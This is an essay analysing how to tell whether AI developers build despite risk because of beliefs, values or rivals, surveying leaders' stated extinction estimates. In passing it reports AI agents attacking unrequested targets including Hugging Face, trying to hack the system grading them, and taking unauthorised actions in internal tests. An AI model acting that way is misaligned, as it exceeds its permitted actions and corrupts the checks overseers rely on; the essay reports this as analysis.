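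Savage replied that the example described the consequences badly. What Mr Smith receives should be described as either "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and each of these can have a fixed value. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory would then require preferences about impossible acts, such as one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu give the example of a traveller who has to imagine arriving by plane although the airline has cancelled the flight. An AI developer would likewise have to value "a cure for cancer and humanity has survived" in a world where humanity is extinct.

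Extinction is an extreme version of the case of the husband to whom nothing matters. A ticket that pays a million dollars if AI kills everyone is worthless both to someone who thinks this impossible and to someone who thinks it 90% likely, because neither could spend the money. Karni and Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980) develops a theory that lets values vary between states. Its probabilities are unique only among states in which some prizes are better than others. Extinction is not such a state if the prizes are sums of money.

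### Choices that change the risk

Unlike Mr Smith, who can't affect the operation, a developer can make a catastrophe more or less likely. The economist Jacques Drèze saw that such influence, which economists call moral hazard, can help separate beliefs from values. In *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, Drèze and Rustichini conclude that observable choices can identify the probabilities assigned by some people who can influence events, but not by people who can't.

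Suppose the two developers could give up part of the benefit of success for a safety measure that halves the probability of catastrophe. The optimistic developer's risk would fall from 2% to 1%, and it would give up at most about 10% of the benefit. The risk-tolerant developer's risk would fall from 20% to 10%, and it would give up at most about 19%, because it thinks the measure would turn catastrophe into success in ten cases out of a hundred, and it values success highly. Their choices differ here, although they agreed about the shelters, which reduced the loss from a catastrophe but not its probability.

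But this works only if the observer knows how much each developer thinks the measure reduces the risk, which is another belief. If the risk-tolerant developer thought the measure less effective, it too might give up only 10%. People's choices can also be poor evidence of their beliefs when they can influence the event. Drèze's example is an archer who can win $100 by missing a target. He may accept the bet because he intends to miss, so his accepting it shows little about how good a shot he thinks he is. Baccelli finds that influence over events identifies beliefs only under special assumptions, one of which is that exerting it is equally burdensome for the person however they use it.

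### Asking people

Manski proposes asking people for their probabilities instead of inferring them from choices. The answers can be careless or dishonest, and even sincere answers about AI shift with the wording of the question. They are still informative because they provide evidence separate from the decision the observer is trying to explain.

A developer's stated probability of catastrophe does not determine its threshold, the highest risk it would accept. If a developer with no rivals estimates the risk at 20% and builds, its threshold must be above 20%. If it estimates 2% and builds, its threshold could be anything above 2%. A low estimate can therefore establish a belief gap without ruling out a value gap.

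To find the threshold, someone could ask, "If you knew that the risk was 20%, would you still build?" The optimistic developer should answer no and the risk-tolerant developer yes. Karni and Schmeidler use a more elaborate version of this approach, in which people compare lotteries with stated probabilities, so their own forecasts don't affect the answers. Baccelli shows that the method can distinguish a husband who thinks his wife's death is impossible from one to whom nothing would matter after she died. But some of the comparisons require two conflicting beliefs at once. Nobody ever makes such a choice, so the answers are statements about preferences that can't be checked against behaviour. A developer may also find it easy to promise restraint at a risk it never expects to face.

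### Betting on the end of the world

Bets can discourage careless answers, and a bet on extinction can be arranged so that both sides get to use the money. The person who expects humanity to survive pays first, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if humanity survives to an agreed date. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

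Without interest, the bet favours Yudkowsky if the probability of the world ending is above 50% and Caplan if it is below. But Yudkowsky holds Caplan's $100 for 13 years. If both men could earn 2% a year above inflation, that money would grow to about $129, and the dividing line would fall to 35%. At 5.5% it would grow to $200, and Yudkowsky would break even if he were certain the world would survive. He could then accept the bet simply as a loan, without expecting the world to end.

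The value of money in the surviving world also matters. Someone who expected AI to make everybody ten times richer by 2030 might agree to repay $200 because they would hardly miss it. Nobody can collect after extinction, and paying in advance solves that problem, but the bettors still have to compare a dollar today with a dollar in a very different future.

People also bet for reasons other than expected profit. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports a second wager, with Greg Colbourn. Colbourn also bet €10,000 with someone else. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, he agreed that part of that bet's value came from starting a debate and publicly defending a radical idea, and he thought a smaller sum would have had less impact. Someone who wants publicity may accept odds that their true estimate wouldn't justify. For the head of an AI company,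 a bet's effect on investors and staff could matter far more than any plausible stake.

The terms of a bet also limit what it measures. Under the agreement between Caplan and Yudkowsky, the world counts as ended only if no biological humans live on the Earth's surface. A person could therefore expect AI to take permanent control of society by 2030 and still take Caplan's side.

### Changing one thing at a time

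Another approach is to watch how a developer responds when one of its circumstances changes. A developer that builds because it thinks the risk is low should respond to evidence of danger. One that builds because others would bear the loss should respond if it has to bear that loss itself, and one that builds because its rivals are building should respond if they stop.

The table applies three such changes to examples from earlier sections. In the first column of predictions, the developer accepts evidence that the risk is 20%, the comparison group's estimate. In the second, it must count the whole loss from a catastrophe, whoever causes it. In the third, it becomes certain that its rivals will not build.

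| Reason for building | Estimate and threshold at the start | Accepts that the risk is 20% | Bears the whole loss | Rivals stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief gap | 2% and 10% | Stops | Builds | Builds |
| Cost-shifting | 20% and 30% | Builds | Stops | Builds |
| Valuation difference | 20% and 30% | Builds | Builds | Builds |
| More dangerous rival | 20% and 10% | Builds | Builds | Stops |

The size of each change matters. Evidence that the risk was 40% would also stop the two developers with value gaps if they had no rivals, because 40% exceeds their thresholds of 30%. If the optimistic developer took new evidence seriously but raised its estimate from 2% to only 8%, it would keep building. A developer's safety spending or pace of work may show a response that its decision whether to build does not.

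The valuation difference is the hardest explanation to confirm, because it predicts that none of the changes will stop the developer, and a combination of other reasons predicts the same. Suppose a developer estimated the risk at 2% and had a threshold of 30% because it shifted part of the loss to others. It would continue after learning that the risk was 20%. It would also continue if it bore the whole loss, because its threshold would fall only to 10%, still above its estimate. It would stop only if it both learned that the risk was 20% and bore the whole loss.

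The conditions that affect a developer's decision usually change together. An accident that shows AI to be more dangerous may also lead governments to impose liability and rivals to slow down. If a developer then pauses, a belief gap, cost-shifting or fear of rivals could equally well explain why it had been building. No one can make a company bear the full loss from extinction either, so an observer has to watch how it responds to liability for smaller disasters and assume that it would treat extinction similarly.

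### When the decision comes first

All these methods assume that a person has an estimate and a threshold, and that either can change without the other. But someone who is unsure whether the risk is 2% or 20% may act on the higher figure to be safe. An observer might then conclude that this person estimates the risk at 20%, when the person considers 20% the worst plausible case. Baccelli notes that when economists infer beliefs from such cautious choices, the result seems to mix what people believe with how much they dislike uncertainty.

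Values can also change beliefs. A founder who has already decided to build may, through motivated reasoning, lower their estimate of the risk to fit that decision, and then sincerely report the lower figure.

Changing one circumstance at a time can't fully solve this problem. Suppose the founder's threshold stays at 10%, and a new law makes the company liable for more of the harm it causes. Building is now less attractive, so the founder has less reason to dismiss the evidence of danger. Their estimate rises from 5% to 15%, and the company stops building. In the table, stopping in response to liability is a sign of cost-shifting, but here the company stopped because the founder's belief changed.

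## What AI leaders have said about the risk and why they go on

Developers' decision to build AI doesn't reveal their reasons, so this section looks at what people in the industry say. A complete statement would give a probability, the outcome and period it covers, a reason for building, and a condition under which the speaker would stop. Hardly anyone has given all four. The stopping condition is most often missing, and it would help the most because it points to the speaker's reason for building.

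Many of the best-known people who speak about AI risk sell chips to frontier developers, invest in them or do research, but don't run one. A chip supplier's low estimate of the risk explains why the supplier wants AI built, but the developers that buy the chips may have other reasons for building it.

### Estimates near zero

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. Nvidia is a major partner and supplier to both OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, 2026). In September 2026, he told CBS News that there was "a 0 per cent chance" of the world ending by 2030 (quoted at greater length in Kumar, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*).

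That figure covers only about four years, but Huang also called the idea of extinction within ten years completely wrong and put its probability at zero, according to *黄仁勋专访火力全开* (小金牙, 2026), an account of the full 46-minute interview. Evan Hubinger puts the probability of extinction in the same period at more than 10%. A literal zero is hard to defend for any physically possible event, but someone who rounds to the nearest per cent could say "0%" and still accept the forecasting-tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a disaster by 2030.

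Huang has become more emphatic. By early December 2025 he had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI takeover was "extremely unlikely", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan an 'AI doomsday'*. In July 2026 he told Axios that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense". In August he said that AI labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Dina (2026) pointed this out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* when the CBS interview appeared a few weeks later.

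He advised the industry to "go as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else". Taken literally, this means he would want the same speed even if every competitor stopped, so competition is not his reason for it. But in July he had warned that overreacting to AI could weaken America's competitive edge.

Huang does make it a condition that companies never ship unsafe products. He told CBS that concern about safety is justified but talk of doomsday isn't, and that AI companies should move more researchers and computing power into safety as they turn from laboratories into product companies. He compared this to aviation, where he said more people work on safety than on developing new aircraft. But his condition applies only to release. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic have taken unauthorised actions against outside companies during internal tests, and a rule about shipping would have come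 too late to prevent them.

These statements fit a belief gap but say nothing about Huang's threshold.

In 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, gave several reasons for building AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June), he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", arguing that AI is code that people write and control and has no wants of its own. He also argued that the greatest danger was China winning the AI race. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October), he wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. Andreessen thus thinks the risk is very low, gives the benefits great weight, and fears a rival. He would probably still support building AI if any one of these views changed, so his statements establish a belief gap but don't show that it is the reason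 he supports building.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company at the end of 2025. Press reports in 2024 said he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01%, lower than the chance of an asteroid doing so. They gave no time period for the estimate. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He said that machines more intelligent than people were many years away, and that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it".

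LeCun's last remark implies that he would stop if he accepted other people's estimate of the risk, as we would expect if a belief gap explains the disagreement. The promise is easy for him to make because he doesn't expect to face that situation, and he didn't say how much risk would count as unsafe. Still, nothing in the remark suggests that he is unusually willing to accept risk.

### Dario Amodei

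Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most quoted figure from the head of a frontier developer. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at an Axios conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*.

Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's answer was broader than that, and he didn't give a time period. In a 2023 podcast interview, he had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) includes losing control of AI, its use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption among the serious risks. A person could put the chance of at least one of these going very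 badly at 25% and the chance of extinction at a few per cent. The two figures from 2025 also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed outcome, so he was probably giving a rough impression.

Suppose someone nevertheless read the 25% as Anthropic's own risk of causing a catastrophe and assumed that nobody else could build advanced AI. To go ahead, Amodei would then need a threshold above 25%, so he would have to consider the loss less than three times as large as the benefit. The comparison group in the earlier examples considers the loss nine times as large, so this would be a big value gap.

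But Amodei was describing how AI as a whole might turn out, including systems that other companies build. A developer with the comparison group's values could estimate its own risk at 25% and still build if it thought a rival was 90% likely to build otherwise, could stop that rival by building first, and put the rival's risk above about 27%. A 25% estimate is therefore compatible with ordinary values.

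He explains his reasons more fully in his essays. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, he writes that not building either deprives humanity of AI's benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The first possibility corresponds to the threshold rule without a rival, and the second to the rule with one. But they leave out the case in which Anthropic abstains and OpenAI or Google builds, since neither company is an authoritarian power. For that case he relies on a different argument, that a careful and commercially successful company can make its competitors compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

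Amodei also expects very large benefits from AI, which he thinks could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He says he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. In Jones's growth model, the prospect of longer lives raises the acceptable risk far more than the prospect of wealth does, so someone with Amodei's expectations could accept a high risk without shifting any of the harm to others. Part of his disagreement with more cautious people would then be factual, about medicine, and the rest might be a difference in values, if he gives more weight than they do to saving those who are now ill.

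Amodei has come close to stating a condition for changing course. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned against "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". The evidence would also have to be specific enough to write rules that had a chance of working.

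By September he had decided that companies must slow down, and he named two developments that had convinced him. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He wrote that it had greatly sped up progress since about the summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That much damage would exceed the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' study, but it would be very far from extinction.

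Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Studying their dangers, he argued, would have been like investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show this behaviour, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, too, a pause is often most useful once researchers have the real system to work with.

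This change of mind shows that evidence of danger affects the pace Amodei favours, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe would have to be for him to stop. He says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and most of his three-step plan depends on other companies and governments. He comes closest to setting a limit when he says that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He also wants pacing to preserve Anthropic's commercial position and America's lead, so concern about rivals still shapes his plan for slowing down.

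Amodei has acknowledged that the people exposed to the risk did not choose him. In a November 2025 *60 Minutes* interview, he said he was uncomfortable with a few company heads making decisions about AI's future (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). This addresses Häggström's objection about consent. But to tell whether Amodei is shifting losses onto other people, we would need to know how much weight he gives those losses when he decides whether to build, and his remark doesn't show that.

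### Elon Musk

Elon Musk, founder of the AI developer xAI, gives estimates close to Amodei's but has usually described a worse outcome. In February 2025 he told Joe Rogan that there was "only a 20% chance of annihilation" and an 80% chance of a good outcome. If xAI had no rivals and its own work carried that 20% risk, choosing to build would mean that Musk considered the loss from annihilation less than four times as large as the benefit from a good outcome.

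He does expect the benefit to be enormous. He told *The Economist* that AI and robots will make goods so cheap that money won't matter in 2036. Royle (2026) sets this prediction beside more cautious views in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*.

In July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, Musk said that AI would most likely be good, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". A reader could take this as a value gap, with Musk placing some value on witnessing the arrival of superintelligence even if it ends in disaster. The gap would then be cost-shifting rather than a valuation difference, because the benefit would be his while the loss would fall on everyone.

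Musk's 2025 remark also has a more ordinary meaning. Someone who believes that AI is coming whatever they do may take some comfort in being there to watch, but that gives them no reason to help cause it. Musk said something consistent with this reading in July 2023, when he launched xAI. He said he would pause work on digital superintelligence if he could, but a pause didn't seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. That reason for building it applies only while a pause is unrealistic. The 2025 remark doesn't withdraw that reason, but it makes it less certain that Musk would stop if a pause became possible.

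### Sam Altman

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked about the danger for longer than almost any other head of a frontier developer, but he gives no percentage in his best-known remarks. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In January 2023 he told an interviewer that the best case was so good that it was hard to imagine, and the worst was "lights out for all of us". Later that year, as Royle notes, he signed a statement with Amodei and others that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

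The clearest record of Altman's original motive is an email he sent to Musk on 25 May 2015, which became public during their later court fight. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He was writing only to Musk, who was also afraid of Google. In terms of the threshold rule, Altman put r, the chance that a rival would build, close to 100%, and preferred his own side's success to Google's. He didn't say whether he thought Google would be more dangerous or would misuse its power.

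In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. A company that meant this would put little value on winning for its own sake. But OpenAI itself would have decided whether a rival was trustworthy enough for the promise to apply.

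In September 2026 Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, according to 小金牙. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further in a blog post on 6 September. Nolan reported that Pachocki called it risky to race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself, and that he favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules that might apply to every company.

Pachocki also argued that developers need more powerful AI to make future AI safe, which is a reason to build even without rivals. This is also a belief about added risk, because people who accept it think building the next model may lower the long-run chance of catastrophe, while those who reject it think each new model raises that chance.

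In his statements from 2015 to 2026, Altman is consistent about the danger but never quantifies it. His stated motive has changed more. In 2015 he wanted to keep Google from developing advanced AI first, and by 2023 he was also stressing how good the best case could be. These statements don't show how he would weigh the two motives if other companies agreed to stop.

### Demis Hassabis and Google

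Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, refuses to put a number on the risk because he thinks it would imply more precision than anyone has. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". His colleague Lila Ibrahim told Royle in August 2026 that the chance of extinction is not zero and that anything beyond that would be a guess. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic even though "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

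None of these statements can establish a belief gap. "Not zero" is consistent with the estimates of both Rosenberg and colleagues' median sceptic, at about 0.1%, and their median concerned participant, at 20% or more. The refusal to give a number doesn't suggest indifference either, since people can take a danger seriously without being able to measure it.

Hassabis has always wanted to build AI for science and medicine. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He answered, "I think so." Since he expects large benefits from AI, his answer suggests that he is moving fast at least partly because of rivals. Huang, by contrast, wants to go fast whatever anyone else does.

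On a panel at the same meeting, Amodei said that he couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He said he was very confident that he and Hassabis could work it out if the contest were only between the two of them. Both men were therefore saying that they would slow down if the others did, and both described the difficulty as the size of the group that would have to agree.

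### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Chief executives have investors and regulators in mind when they speak. Their employees were more blunt in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic.

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On Tuesday 8 September he posted a seven-part thread on X saying that he had resigned after three years of this research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He did not say how likely they thought such a catastrophe was.

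Coxon said Anthropic races because its staff trust nobody else to act responsibly. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, points out that this is the company's founding argument, stated by someone leaving because of it. Coxon thought that private companies should not make this decision alone, and that solving the problem might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

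The next day he told Axios in an interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that the company's fears sometimes went too far, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify pushing ahead. If he was right, his colleagues overestimated the danger from rivals, which made building AI look safer by comparison even though their estimates of the total risk were high.

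Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a collection of reactions from the industry, includes Hubinger's reply to one of Coxon's posts. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Hubinger's post is the most precise statement of risk from a senior employee. If Anthropic had no rivals and the risk he stated came entirely from Anthropic, a person who approved of building would have to consider extinction less than nine times as bad as success is good. But Hubinger, who leads alignment research, didn't say that he approved of building or give a reason for it. Someone in his job might think that the company should stop, but also that the danger would be greater without the people who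 work on alignment.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a thread in his personal capacity that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers who would "abuse the technology or develop it less safely". He said he does safety research at the company in the hope of making an extinction-level outcome less likely.

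Marks's account is useful because executives rarely list commercial incentives among their own reasons, though he is describing other people's motives. Money can also matter to leaders for different reasons. If they want the profits for themselves and discount the harm to everyone else, they are shifting the risk onto others. If they want revenue because they would otherwise lose their place at the frontier to a less careful rival, the commercial incentive is part of their concern about rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both then preparing to go public, which would strengthen either kind of pressure. Marks doesn't say which kind he means or how much each reason contributes.

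His second reason also has two parts. One is that a rival that builds less safely is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The other is that a rival might abuse the technology. Beating such a rival could be worthwhile even if its system were perfectly safe, because everyone else would benefit less from its success. Better safety work by the rival would address only the first concern.

Other employees agreed with Coxon in general terms. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called the account "broadly accurate". Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that the concern was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability to give literal extinction, but he found the pace "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the ways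 AI could go badly.

These replies weaken Coxon's contrast between the two companies, since at least some people at OpenAI had clearly understood the stakes. But they can't show how common the concern is, because Zeteo chose people who were alarmed, and colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to post. Lichtenberg makes a related point about cascades, in which each public statement encourages the next until agreement looks wider than it is.

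Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, was the only one who said what he would pay to reduce the risk. He wrote that he would "burn" his equity for a 1% higher chance that people get out of the situation alive, and that he expected many colleagues would too. Jones's starting value of $10 million for a life implies that an average American would pay about $100,000 for one extra percentage point of survival. With Anthropic's valuation approaching $2 trillion, many employees' shares are probably worth far more than that. Thomas may value his own life more highly than the average person does, as rich people generally do, or he may be counting the other eight billion lives.

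Either way, his offer is some evidence against the idea that staff continue only for the money. But nobody can sell him that extra 1%. He actually has to decide whether to stay at the company, and he doesn't explain that decision in his post.

Amodei responded on 13 September, the day after his essay appeared. According to paddo, he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an interview CBS News published the same day, he said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks.

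Paddo concludes that since both men accept the danger, their disagreement is about who gets to control the technology rather than about the danger itself. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* offers a kinder reading, in which everyone involved is trapped because stopping alone would leave the most advanced work to whoever worries least. Both accounts move too quickly from agreement about total risk to a dispute about power or a shared trap. Coxon and Amodei may still have different beliefs about added risk. For example, they may disagree about whether rivals would respond to restraint by slowing down, and whether Anthropic's presence makes those rivals safer or merely faster.

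### Paul Christiano

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's thread, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He once led alignment research there and helped pioneer training AI models with human feedback. He expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if developers build it without more robust alignment, and wrote that most people could then die, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

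These remarks include no probability or time frame. In a blog post in April 2023, Christiano had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance of one that would kill most people at 11%. He put the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He could therefore have given a p(doom) of 11%, 22% or 46% with the same beliefs, depending on the question.

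The September statement is conditional, so his overall estimate also depends on how likely he thinks developers are to build superintelligence before they know how to align it. The statement reads like a condition for stopping, but as a board member he oversees OpenAI and doesn't run it. Joining the board shows that he thought he could do some good there, but not that he considers OpenAI's risks acceptable. Someone who considered them unacceptable would have had at least as strong a reason to join.

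### Larry Page and digital successors

Everyone quoted so far treats human extinction as a terrible loss. The best-known reported exception is Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk has often said that Page called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to future digital minds. The physicist Max Tegmark heard them argue, and he writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos.

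This would be an extreme valuation difference. Suppose the comparison group values the loss from extinction at 9 and the benefit of success at 1. Someone who thought that AI successors would preserve eight-ninths of what extinction destroys would value the loss at only 1, so their threshold for acceptable risk would be 50% rather than 10%. They would accept their own replacement on the same terms, so they would not be shifting harm onto others. They might not call the outcome a catastrophe, so their p(doom) might also look low.

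However, the evidence for Page's view is second-hand. Musk was competing with Google when he told most versions of the story, and the story helps to explain why he co-founded OpenAI. Tegmark is a better witness, though Musk had donated to the institute he leads. Page has said little about it in public, and he stopped running Google's parent company in 2019. Even if both accounts are accurate, an argument over drinks about a decade ago can't explain what Google does in 2026.

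### Classifying the speakers

The table classifies speakers by their own words or, where noted, by other people's reports. It compares their beliefs with those of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median estimates of the risk were 5% and 10%. Amodei, Musk and Hubinger show no belief gap by that comparison, although each described a somewhat different outcome from the one in the survey.

No speaker admits to shifting risk onto others, and few people would. Marks comes closest to alleging it, but he was describing developers in general. "Undetermined" means the speaker's words fit more than one explanation or the speaker has given no reason.

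| Speaker and role | Stated risk | Classification | Words that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, supplier | Zero, both by 2030 and within ten years (September 2026) | Belief gap | "a 0 per cent chance" |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | No number, but dismisses the idea (June 2023) | Belief gap, with a rival motive and possibly a valuation difference | "category error" |
| Yann LeCun, researcher | Below 0.01%, no period (reported in 2024) | Belief gap | "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it" (June 2023) |
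| Dario Amodei, developer | 25% that things go "really, really badly" (September 2025) | Rival motive, possibly with a valuation difference | "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" (September 2026) |
| Elon Musk, developer | 20% for "annihilation" (February 2025) | Undetermined | Would pause if he could (July 2023), but would "like to be alive to see it happen" (July 2025) |
| Sam Altman, developer | No number | Rival motive in 2015, undetermined in 2026 | "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (May 2015) |
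| Demis Hassabis, developer | "definitely non-zero" (July 2025) | Rival motive, at least for his pace | "I think so", when asked about a pause that everyone joined (January 2026) |
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at a developer | Over 10% for extinction within a decade (September 2026) | Undetermined | "Anthropic is trying its best" |
| Jacob Coxon, on Anthropic's staff | No number (September 2026) | Rival motive, reported | "believe no one else will act responsibly" |
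| Samuel Marks, on AI developers | No number (September 2026) | Rival motive and possibly cost-shifting, reported | "commercial incentives" and "less responsible AI developers" |
| Paul Christiano, board member of a developer | No number, but expects permanent loss of control if superintelligence comes without better alignment (September 2026) | Undetermined | Gives no reason for building |
| Larry Page, former head of a developer's parent company | None | Valuation difference, second-hand | "speciesist", as Musk recalls it |

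## How far words can be trusted and what conduct adds

Sorting leaders by their statements works only if they say what they think. Suppose a chief executive tells the press that the risk is 25% but privately puts it at 2%. An observer would look for a high threshold or a dangerous rival to explain why the company builds AI, when the real explanation is a belief gap. If the executive instead believes 25% but says 2%, the observer would mistake a value gap or a fear of rivals for a belief gap.

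### Reasons to misstate the risk

A frightening estimate can be good publicity because it implies that the product is powerful. The blogger Rod Trent (2026) makes this charge against Anthropic in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Trent describes a loop in which the company releases the most capable model it can, publishes a report on how dangerous such models are, and then asks for rules that only a few companies can afford. Trent argues that talk of catastrophe impresses investors, recruits and lawmakers at once, and that Anthropic has a share offering to promote. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making the case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

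Regulation can favour large companies even when it applies to everyone, because auditors and lawyers cost a small company a bigger share of its revenue. Anthropic does say that the rules it wants should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

Developers also have good reasons to understate the risk. A company that puts a high risk estimate in writing has created evidence against itself if its product later does serious harm. Investors may fear that a worried company will slow down, and so may the government. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September 2026 that America couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause". A share offering creates pressure in both directions, because hiding a known risk in the prospectus invites lawsuits but dwelling on it may put buyers off. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in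 *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had filed its offering documents by late October.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Most leaders of the largest technology firms have played down the risk of extinction from AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". In 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and in 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described fears of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid. There are exceptions, such as Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. These firms have profited enormously from the AI boom, so we would expect them to talk about extinction if it sold AI. That most of their leaders play it down is good evidence against an industry-wide sales tactic. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic,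 because a young company that needs attention and talented researchers may gain more from sounding dramatic than Microsoft would.

The timing of Altman's warnings also fits poorly with the marketing theory. He called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence before OpenAI was founded, and he became more optimistic as the company grew. In November 2023 he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." He may have changed his mind, or he may have had more to lose by then from alarming people.

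Warnings can also harm the companies that issue them. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit hidden security flaws. Axios reported that the disclosure pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later had to suspend two of its own models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company might have intended its warning as marketing and misjudged how the government would react, but in that case the marketing failed.

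Coxon's resignation cost him money too. Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four, so he gave up all of his, Axios reported. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still has shares in OpenAI, but he attacked that company in his thread as well. His departure is strong evidence that he was sincere, though it shows little about what his former bosses believe.

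Coxon says executives sound more afraid in private than in public, which suggests that their public statements understate the risk they see. Nobody else can check those conversations, and people may exaggerate their fears to worried colleagues just as they soften them for the press. If he is right, though, belief gaps explain less of what these companies do than their public statements imply, and competition with rivals or a high tolerance for risk must explain more.

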